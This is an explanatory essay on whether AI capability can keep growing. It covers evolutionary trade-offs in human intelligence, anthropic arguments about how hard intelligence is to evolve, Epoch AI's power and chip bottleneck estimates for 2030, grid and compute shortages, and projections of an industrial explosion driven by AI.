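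Being better at one mental task can also make a person worse at others. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man, known as S., whose memory seemed to have no limits. S. had trouble recognising faces because he remembered each changing expression rather than the features that stay the same. People with a large working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once, often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring.

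Hills and Hertwig expect such losses to outweigh the gains once evolution has balanced two abilities against each other. If each ability has diminishing returns, increasing one beyond the best balance gains less than the other loses. But "best" here means leaving the most surviving offspring, so a change that worsens this balance could still suit someone who cares more about proving theorems than about spotting predators. Hills and Hertwig accept that people could improve on the human mind, but consider an all-round "supermind" extremely unlikely on evolutionary grounds.

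### When can people improve on evolution?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest testing each proposed improvement to the human body or mind by asking, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If nobody can answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer.

Circumstances have changed the trade-off. Extra brain growth before birth would once have endangered both mother and child, but many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections. A drug that made people burn more calories in return for more mental energy would have been dangerous in a famine, but many people today would welcome it.

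People also want something different from what natural selection favours. An unusually compassionate person might have spared enemies who later returned to kill him. He would have left fewer descendants, but his neighbours might have been better off, and society might now want more people like him.

The remaining answer is that evolution couldn't produce some improvements. Genes code for proteins, which work in water and exert only weak chemical forces, so no animal could evolve a titanium skeleton and none is likely to have evolved fast silicon chips. Evolution can also get stuck when every small step toward an improvement makes things worse. A smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, for example, so natural selection may keep the appendix from shrinking even if people would be better off with none.

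Sometimes evolution hasn't had enough time to spread a useful trait. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a recessive gene that raises an animal's reproductive success by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% to 50% of a population. Writing has existed for only about 5,500 years, or 220 human generations. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe therefore suspect that fairly small changes to the brain could make people much better at handling written symbols, though perhaps worse at smelling or navigating.

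A good answer removes one reason to expect failure, but doesn't show that the improvement will work. Sleeping less, for instance, would use extra calories, which people can now easily get. But sleep has other functions that scientists don't fully understand, so a drug that replaced it might do unforeseen harm.

### What changes in a data centre

Bostrom and Sandberg wrote their test for changes to people, but we can ask the same question about machines. If a data centre could think better than a brain, why didn't brains evolve to think that well? All three kinds of answer apply. The table compares the main limits, using an electricity price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

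| Limit | In a human body | In a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for another 20 W of thinking | 410 kilocalories a day, a fifth of a 2,000-kilocalorie diet | About 5 cents of electricity a day |
| Size | The skull, and at birth the mother's pelvis and energy supply | Land, buildings and the number of chips |
| Cooling | Blood at body temperature | Chilled water, and room to spread out |
| Time for a signal to cross | 17 milliseconds for 167 millimetres, in an axon carrying signals at 10 metres per second | Half a microsecond for 100 metres of optical fibre |

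A designer also doesn't need a machine to find a mate, fight infections or save energy for the next famine. Zahid Padamsey told Quanta Magazine that mental fatigue evolved to stop people from burning too much energy. Concentrated effort raises the brain's energy use 5% above its resting rate, so 20 days of it use as much extra energy as the brain normally uses in a day. That could have decided whether our ancestors starved. A designer has no reason to build the same fatigue into a computer.

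Evolutionary trade-offs therefore give no reason to expect a machine's abilities to stop at the human level, which reflects the limits that food supply and childbirth placed on the brain of one primate species. But this doesn't show that engineers know how to use cheap electricity to make machines think better.

### Trade-offs that any machine faces

Communication delay affects machines of every kind, and it affects data centres more than brains when measured against the speed of their parts. A signal crosses 100 metres of optical fibre in half a microsecond, over 30,000 times faster than it crosses a brain. But an H100 chip goes through about 900 cycles in that time, while a neuron firing at its maximum rate of about a thousand times per second could fire only 17 times while a signal crosses the brain. This relative delay matters most for work that has to run step by step.

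Each operation also uses energy, and a faster or more reliable operation usually uses more. Engineers who shorten a model's numbers from 16 bits to 8 give up some accuracy to save energy, the same kind of compromise that Sengupta and colleagues describe in neurons. A data centre has far more energy available than a brain, but its owner still has to choose between running a larger model and running a smaller one more often.

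Any system that learns or searches also has to choose between using the best option it has found so far (exploitation) and looking for a better one (exploration). Hills and Hertwig's equation applies to a computer program as much as to a person, but the best setting differs. If the switching time in their example were half a second instead of five seconds, the best length of time to stay before switching would fall from about three seconds to just over one, and the average payoff would nearly triple.

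A company can also run some copies of an AI system that persist with one approach and others that switch quickly, and then keep the best result. The trade-offs that Hills and Hertwig describe arise because a single brain has to handle every task. Specialised copies avoid much of this problem, but they need more chips, and someone has to decide how many of each kind to run.

### Evolution as evidence that intelligence can be built

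Other writers draw the opposite lesson from evolution. Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that since evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, people can probably produce it too, and before long.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) lays out the argument that because evolution produced human intelligence, producing it can't be very hard for an evolutionary process. The argument then infers that it shouldn't be extremely hard for engineers, who, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. In one version, engineers rerun evolution on computers, but that would take vastly more computation than anyone has. The other version requires separate reasons to be confident in engineers, which evolution can't provide.

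The trade-offs discussed above partly support this argument. Intelligence used energy and slowed animals' growth, and it was of little value to those that would die young anyway. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection therefore often didn't favour it, and that much of selection's effect went into unrelated contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Engineers could select for intelligence alone. On this view, human intelligence is less difficult to produce than the millions of years it took to evolve would suggest.

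The main objection is that a single success may not show how hard intelligence is to evolve, because of an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone able to wonder about the matter would live on a planet where it had appeared. People would observe their own existence whether intelligence was easy or almost impossible to evolve, so that observation seems to provide no evidence either way.

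Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms; if it lands tails, a thousand. You wake up and learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all the people who exist. You would certainly be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but would have only a 1% chance of being in one if it landed tails. Learning that your room is among the first ten therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses under which more people exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so learning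 the number leaves the two equally likely.

The self-indication assumption makes it nearly certain that intelligence isn't extraordinarily hard to evolve, because there would be vastly more observers like us if it evolved easily. But the assumption would make this nearly certain even against overwhelming biological evidence. It also implies that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us if there is any chance that it does. A principle that settles questions about biology and astronomy with almost no evidence is a poor basis for forecasting technology. The self-sampling assumption leaves open how hard intelligence is to evolve, so the details of evolutionary history matter.

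### Crows, octopuses and the timing of evolution

Observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they need not find it in other branches of life. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive rivals to protect their stores of food. Without training, one captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

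This makes it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to memory, learning and tool use. But Shulman and Bostrom caution that an octopus's way of thinking might not extend to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to most other tasks. They also note that all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and that nervous systems as we know them may have been very hard to evolve.

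The difficulty of the step from crow to human intelligence is also uncertain. The absence of other living species at the human level is only weak evidence that the step was hard, because the first species to reach that level may usually prevent others from following. People have driven many large animals to extinction and taken over the role of main tool user.

The physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligence took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, a large part of the time that the planet can support life. There is no obvious reason for the typical time to evolve intelligence to be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, intelligence would probably have appeared earlier on Earth. Carter therefore thought it was probably much longer than a star's lifetime, which would mean that most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

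The same reasoning limits how many unlikely steps evolution could have needed. Suppose evolution had to complete n steps in order, each so hard that it would normally take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. Among the rare planets that complete them all, the share that finish within a fraction f of the available time is fⁿ. Earth took about 4.5 billion years and may have had about 1.1 billion left, so f is about 0.8. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of successful planets would have finished so early. With twenty, the formula gives about 1%.

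So there were probably only a handful of such steps, and at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A single step could still have been extremely hard. But if the hard step was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore it, since computers need neither. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under the self-sampling assumption, the record gives mixed and perhaps moderate support to the claim that intelligence isn't exceptionally hard to evolve.

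### Human brains, emulations and designed AI

The argument that greater intelligence brings disadvantages is most convincing for changes to human brains. A drug or gene that sharpens one ability acts on a system in which natural selection has already balanced many abilities, and the mixed results with stimulants are consistent with this. Larger brains would help only a limited amount. Bostrom and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability, which means that differences in size account for about 16% of the differences in ability between people. Improvements are most plausible where someone can identify the old disadvantage and show that it has disappeared, as with the need for extra calories, or that people are willing to accept it.

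An emulation would escape the limits that food, birth and cooling place on a brain, but it would start with the original person's memory limits and balance between focus and flexibility. Programmers could in principle add neurons or shorten signal delays. But a brain develops around its own delays, and changing them might upset the timing it depends on. Each such change would therefore raise the question of why people haven't already evolved that way. Researchers could, however, try a change on one copy and discard that copy if the change failed, which they can't do with a person's brain. The argument about blind search has little bearing on whether emulation is feasible, because a team that copies a brain doesn't have to discover how to design one.

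The trade-offs of the human body don't establish an upper limit for AI built from scratch. Its designers still have to deal with delay, energy use and the choice between exploring and exploiting, but these constrain AI differently, so the best balance between them is different too. The evidence from crows and octopuses makes it somewhat more likely that engineers can find a workable design, because it counts against the idea that useful intelligence depends on a long series of lucky accidents. It doesn't show how long the search will take, which depends on how good the engineers' methods are and how much computation they can use.

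## Can electricity and chip supply keep up with AI's growth?

AI models have improved partly because companies train them with more and more computation. In 2024, the computation used in the largest training runs (the calculations that set a model's parameters) was growing about fourfold a year. Forecasts that rely on this growth assume that power stations, grids and chip factories can expand fast enough to sustain it, even if running one finished superintelligence would take little electricity.

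### Epoch's estimate for 2030

In August 2024 the research institute Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a bottleneck analysis of this assumption. Epoch AI estimated how much of each input a developer could obtain in 2030, converted each amount into the largest training run it would allow, and looked for the smallest of these runs. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip.

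| Input | Supply for one training run in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at linked sites across the United States | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time, given signal delays | Two to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

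Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and training runs would reach that size by then if their compute kept growing fourfold a year. The researchers expected power to be the tightest constraint, followed by chips, but their estimated ranges for the two overlap so much that the order is uncertain.

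The data estimate relies on a rule of thumb that a model trains most efficiently on 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. The web holds about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters:

6 × (2.5 × 10¹³) × (5 × 10¹⁴) = 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Text alone therefore falls short of 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch expected images and video to roughly triple the usable data, which would allow about ten times as much computation. Developers could also train on text generated by other models, though this might double the total computation. It was unclear how useful either substitute would be, so data has the widest range in the table.

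The time limit is another case of Amdahl's law. A model trains on its data in batches, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order before the next can start. At 120 microseconds per layer, a model with about 850 layers takes a tenth of a second per batch, so a nine-month run can process 230 million batches. If each batch contains 60 million tokens, the run can reach 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times what Epoch's conclusion requires.

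The bottlenecks in chip production come after a factory has made the processors. The two million H100s that Epoch expected Nvidia to ship in 2024 would have used only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. But each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data very quickly, and specialised packaging to join the two. Epoch expected these steps to limit growth in chip output to between 30% and 100% a year.

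### From 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained in 2024 with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At 1,700 W each, with cooling and other equipment, they needed up to 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected three changes to reduce the power it needs. Chips would become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers would replace 16-bit ones and double the efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long:

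27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI rounds this to 6 GW. The weakest assumption is that training runs will get longer, because developers who spend most of a year on one run can't use the better training methods that appear in the meantime. If runs still lasted 72 days, the power would be about 17 GW. Epoch and EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, later expected runs to lengthen more slowly and forecast that the largest would draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

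Epoch assumed that American data-centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that non-AI uses would need 60 GW of that. The best-supplied company might control a third of the remaining 30 GW and use 80% of its share for one training run, or about 8 GW. This is only about 2 GW more than the run would require.

Two of these assumptions now look wrong, in opposite directions. According to the later work with EPRI, training uses only about a third of AI's power, and experiments and serving customers use the rest. That share would give the company 3.3 GW for its run. But according to the same work, American AI capacity could plausibly exceed 50 GW by 2030, which would raise the figure to 5.5 GW. The two errors nearly cancel, so the run remains borderline.

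### What has happened since 2024

Chip supply has grown roughly as Epoch AI expected. Its 2024 analysis assumed that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's, so if output grew 30% to 100% a year, the computing capacity of new chips would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. In October 2026, Epoch reported that the capacity of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth had been about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

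The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million. Epoch assumed that one developer could obtain a fifth of the world total, so that total would have to reach about 100 million. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will pass that number in early 2028.

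Individual sites have also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first in November, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware. Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. These estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Including an extra fifth for cooling and other losses, New Carlisle can draw about 46 times as much power as Llama's training run did.

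Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Computing capacity is growing at least as fast as before, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months.

Keeping up that pace until 2028 will be harder. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed the sites already under construction. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and no site on the list was due to surpass it until October 2027. The largest site planned for January 2028 would have 3.7 million, but doubling every seven months would require about 6.5 million. A company could still close this gap by building quickly, because sites have taken between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW.

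Data center delays have so far lasted months. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed the sites likely to pass 1 GW of total power in 2026. It projected January for New Carlisle, which passed 1 GW by late March. Colossus 2 was due in February, but in April it still had only half the capacity planned for July. Abilene was due in July and had reached about 1 GW by November.

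The largest training run that outsiders have had enough information to estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That was ahead of the trend, since fourfold growth from the largest runs of 2024 would have produced about 2 × 10²⁶ by then. From Grok 4's level, growth of about threefold a year would reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030.

The hardware for a training run that keeps up with the trend in late 2026 also exists. Colossus 2's planned 1.1 million H100-equivalents are about 70 times the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1. If they ran as efficiently for 72 days, they would perform 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice what the fourfold trend requires for November 2026. But such a run would leave no computing capacity at the site for customers or other experiments.

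### A shortage of computation for users

Companies also need chips to run their models for customers, and demand for this may be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its newest generation on sale, could generate with a large open model. To generate each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and a record of the preceding text from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The chips could generate about 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of preceding text per request, but only 500 million with 128,000, which is typical of some coding agents.

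Epoch estimated that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second and growing about tenfold a year, while supply grew 3.4-fold. The highest demand estimate already exceeds capacity for the longest requests, and at those growth rates it would exceed capacity for short requests in mid-2027. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their models are. The demand estimates also assume today's prices, and demand would shrink if prices rose.

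The capacity to run AI agents has since grown faster than this. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, although the chips' raw computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold increase is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

AI companies have already begun to ration computing power. Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their usage limits sooner at busy times, and OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Part of the problem is a shortage of memory. Agents stay affordable largely by storing text they have already processed, which takes a lot of memory, according to Alderson's *The coming AI compute crunch*. When Epoch wrote its first analysis, suppliers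 had already sold nearly all their high-bandwidth memory until 2026, and the shortage has lasted beyond that date. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that new factories should ease the shortages of chips and memory by late 2027 or early 2028.

### The grid

Electricity supply takes longer to expand. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports a finding by the insurance broker Howden that American data centres' power demand has grown 19% a year since 2000, while the grid has grown 2% a year. These are growth rates, so they don't show that demand exceeds supply tenfold, as TechRadar's headline implies. Data centres accounted for 5% of the grid in 2025, and at that share, 19% growth adds about 1% to total demand a year, half of what the grid gains. If both rates continue, data centres will absorb all of the grid's growth by about 2030, even if nobody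 else uses more. After that, they would have to generate their own electricity or take it from other customers.

Developers have requested far more power than they will use. Their requests for American grid connections total 1,066 GW, or about 83% of the country's large-scale generating capacity, according to TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'*. Many file the same project with several utilities, and some are speculators with no customer. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to about 28% of the total. When the utility Exelon began requiring financial guarantees, the data-centre demand it considered highly probable fell from 18 GW to 11 GW.

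Electricity is nonetheless in short supply. PJM, the largest American grid operator, holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity for future years. In summer 2026 the price hit its cap for the third time in a row, and PJM still fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability target. Epoch found in 2024 that new power plants had recently waited five years on average for a grid connection. Transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete.

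Some obstacles are local or political. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, lists shortages of skilled workers and equipment, as well as opposition from residents. The Week's *Data centers* reports that New Mexico regulators blocked a gas pipeline for an Oracle project, and that Oracle then took legal steps to protect itself against delay or cancellation. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data-centre capacity may be built in the near term.

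### How much could power slow AI down?

If capacity doubles every ten months and half of what is planned never gets built, the trend falls ten months behind and then continues at the same rate. If the growth rate itself falls, the delay gets longer every year.

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* can be used to test the growth rate. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the agency counts 120 GW of data-centre capacity worldwide, for AI and all other uses, and expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, of which three-quarters, or 90 GW, would be for AI. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if all of them ran at full power, including cooling and other equipment. Together, these figures suggest that AI will have about 120 GW of capacity in 2030.

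AI chips are on course to need more electricity than the agency expects. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, so if computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the power it needs will grow 1.8-fold (2.5 ÷ 1.4). From 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would pass 120 GW in spring 2028 and reach about 550 GW by the end of 2030, more than the 477 GW that American power stations produced on average in 2023. Unless builders find far more electricity than the agency expects, growth in AI computing will slow before 2030.

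Such a slowdown would still leave room for the training run that Epoch forecast. If AI's power supply quadruples to 120 GW by the end of 2030 and efficiency improves 40% a year, the world's computing capacity will grow about 21-fold, to about 320 million H100-equivalents. The run needs about 20 million of them, or 6%. Even if AI's power supply had stayed at 30 GW, a 6 GW run would use a fifth of it, so a government or a few companies working together could power it by cutting other uses.

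Forecasts that depend on having enormous numbers of AI workers soon are the most vulnerable to a power shortage. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* argues that most energy forecasts are based on the expected supply of chips and data centres and don't account for how much computation ambitious uses of AI would require. A shortage could therefore limit how many copies of a capable system people can run, even if there is enough power to train it.

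### Is hardware improvement running out?

These projections assume that chips will keep getting better, which Dettmers disputes. He argues that moving data between memory and processor increasingly limits performance, and that designers have nearly used up the improvements that made up for this. One improvement was using shorter numbers. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 sped up arithmetic each time, but a model can't learn if its numbers become too short.

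Dettmers's evidence includes the record of recent Nvidia chips, which the software company Remio summarises on its blog. The generation that includes the H100 was three times as fast as its predecessor and used 1.7 times the power. The next generation, Blackwell, was 2.5 times as fast as the H100's, but used 1.7 times the power and twice the chip area. Performance per watt therefore rose by about 76% and then by about 47%, and performance per unit of area rose by only 25% in the second step. Two steps are too few to establish a trend, but they support his claim that recent gains have depended on larger chips and more power.

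If chip efficiency stopped improving, quadrupling AI's power supply by 2030 would only quadruple its computing capacity, to about 60 million H100-equivalents, and the 2 × 10²⁹ run would need a third of them. A complete stop before 2030 is unlikely because conventional chips still have considerable room to improve, according to theoretical estimates, but slower improvement is plausible.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at Together AI, replied to Dettmers in December 2025. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his view that developers use current chips far below their potential and that designing software and hardware together could yield another tenfold gain. In a January 2026 debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Fu added that today's models don't yet reflect the newest hardware because developers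 trained them on older machines.

The available estimates support Fu's first point. Llama 3.1's training used only about 40% of its chips' rated speed, so full use would have made it 2.5 times as fast. Epoch estimated that chips running models for users reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated memory speed, based on fitting its calculations to 111 test runs published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Gains from fuller use are limited because no program can exceed 100% of a chip's rated speed, but they could make up for a year or so of slower hardware progress. Fu's tenfold gain would also need better chip designs or programs that do less work.

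Money could slow growth before hardware does. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring its computing bill to about $640 billion a year. In June 2026 Epoch projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so further growth would depend on borrowing or new investors. An August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Over several years, though, spending can't keep growing so much faster than the economy.

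### Ways round the shortage

Companies can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, and the United States added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. TechRadar reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines for its sites. At Epoch's 2024 estimate of $900 per kilowatt, the money would buy almost 4 GW, though probably less now that turbines are scarce. Gas plants need pipelines, and neighbours object to the noise. Solar farms need batteries or another source of power to supply a data centre day and night. The International Energy Agency finds that renewables make up nearly half of data centres' power contracts, but coal and gas still produce about 60% of the electricity data centres use.

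AI companies can afford higher electricity prices more easily than most industries because their chips cost far more than the electricity to run them. An H100 costs about $30,000. At the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch gives for data centres, running one at 1,700 W for four years takes about $5,200 of electricity, or 17% of the chip's price. Doubling the electricity price would add only another $5,200. The percentage will rise as the price of chips per operation falls faster than their energy use per operation. Epoch expected that in 2030 powering a training run, including the cost of new power stations, would cost about 40% as much as the chips, which is expensive but affordable for a company that can already buy them.

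A developer can also spread one training run over several sites, as Google has already done. The sites process separate parts of each batch and then exchange their results. Signals need about 110 milliseconds for each exchange on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, so a 300-day run could make up to 240 million updates, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The amount of data exchanged is a tighter limit. With a single 2024 network switch, each exchange for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take five seconds, and the run could reach only 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch expected companies to install enough switches and fibres by 2030 to allow at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

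Better software reduces the computation each task needs. According to Epoch, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this fall. If software keeps improving at even the slowest of these rates, users could get much more from the same power supply. Total electricity use may not fall, though, because cheaper AI makes new uses worthwhile.

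### Signs that supply limits capability

Rising prices and usage limits show that computation is scarce, but not that scarcity is slowing progress on the best models. A company short of chips can shut down customer services and give the chips to its researchers, as OpenAI could do with those that ran Sora. The company might then release its next model on time, though fewer people could afford to use it.

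Changes in chip prices would help show which input is scarce. If electricity and buildings are scarcer than chips, unused chips will pile up and their price will fall, while the rent for chips already running will rise. The Week quotes the columnist Chris Bryant's warning that AI companies could end up with "too many chips and not enough operable server farms", but notes that chipmakers have not yet raised the alarm. If chips or memory are scarcer, buyers will install every chip they can get and some powered buildings will stand empty.

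To show that the supply of electricity or chips limits AI capability, researchers would need evidence that the largest training runs were growing more slowly because developers with enough money couldn't get them. Scores on difficult tests would also have to improve more slowly, after allowing time for training and release. If scores kept rising at the old rate, better software would be compensating for the missing computation. A slowdown that began when investors withdrew, or when a company paused training for safety reasons, would not be evidence of a physical shortage.

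Comparing developers would help to separate the effect of computing capacity from other causes of AI progress. Epoch estimates that a large data centre Huawei built in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. If developers with so much less capacity keep matching the leaders' results within a few months, computation is not the main limit on what models can do, although they could also keep up by copying the leaders' methods. If they fall further behind as the difference in capacity grows, supply probably matters a great deal.

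## Where would growth driven by AI run out of resources?

A shortage of electricity or chips can hold AI back for some years, but people can build more power stations and factories, and AI-controlled robots might build them faster. The limits to this growth depend on how much software and chips can still improve, how many chips the planet can power and cool, and whether more computation keeps making AI more capable.

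### Three feedback loops

Forethought's 2025 note on physical limits estimates how much further effective compute could grow, where effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better software. It describes three feedback loops in which AI could speed up its own progress: writing better software, designing better chips, and building more chips.

| Feedback loop | Room for growth (orders of magnitude) | Basis |
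|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | A human lifetime of learning, and a guess at how far machines could improve on it |
| Chip design | 6 | The Landauer limit |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | AI's share of electricity, and the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| Chip production in space | 9 more | The sun's entire output |

The factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Software alone could raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude, and software and chip design together by 18. All three loops could raise it by 23 on Earth, or by 32 with all the sun's energy. Forethought presents these totals as ceilings and warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before AI reaches them.

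The estimate for chip production starts with AI using 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could increase humanity's energy supply 3,000-fold. Together, these changes would let AI's energy use grow 300,000-fold. Newer figures give a similar result. Humanity uses about 20 TW, so a 3,000-fold increase would supply 60,000 TW. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need 30 GW. If AI took 10% to 30% of the larger supply, it would have 200,000 to 600,000 times that much power.

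The estimate of six orders of magnitude of improvement from chip design is probably one to three orders too high, unless chips become largely reversible. Chips of the present kind can improve by only about two orders of magnitude.

The software estimate is the least certain of the three and contributes the most to the total on Earth. Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 30 years of a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It also assumes that training GPT-6, which had not yet been released, would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn, so better software could make learning at least five orders of magnitude more efficient.

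Forethought then adds four to ten more, arguing that human learning is far from the limit. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and the brain evolved through blind search under biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

Each step could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, would alone change the first estimate from five orders of magnitude to anything from three to seven. The training figure for GPT-6 was an extrapolation from earlier models, and Grok 4's training took only about 500 times the computation of the assumed human lifetime. The comparison also leaves out whatever evolution had built into the brain at birth. The additional four to ten orders of magnitude are a judgement about what might be possible, because nobody has built the learning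 systems they describe.

### How fast could robots build an economy?

Software can improve inside existing data centres, but making more chips takes mines, factories and power stations. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that physical production could also grow explosively once robots can do all the work of making more robots. They expect this to start later than an intelligence explosion and run more slowly. AI would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold, and robots would then gradually replace the workers.

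Davidson and Hadshar estimate the pace from today's factories. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. If it made only more buildings and machines, it would double in about two years. They expect AI management to make factories two to four times as productive, which would shorten the doubling time to a year or less. The estimate leaves out the mines, power companies and other suppliers that would also have to grow.

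Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, includes suppliers when he calculates how fast an economy's physical capital could reproduce itself without human labour. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that output could double roughly every year. A later part of the series allows for cheaper, short-lived equipment and for production methods that American industry used in earlier decades, and calculates a doubling time of four to eight months.

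The slowest sector sets the pace. A power station, for example, has to run for some time before its output repays everything that went into it, including the steel and the machines that made the steel. If this payback time is τ and construction takes a time L, the fastest possible growth rate r satisfies:

r = e^(−rL) ÷ τ

With a payback time of one year and instant construction, output could double every eight months. Doubling would take about a year if construction took six months, and about 15 months if construction took a year. With current technology, energy production limits growth the most, so faster robots would not help much unless they also made power plants cheaper or quicker to build.

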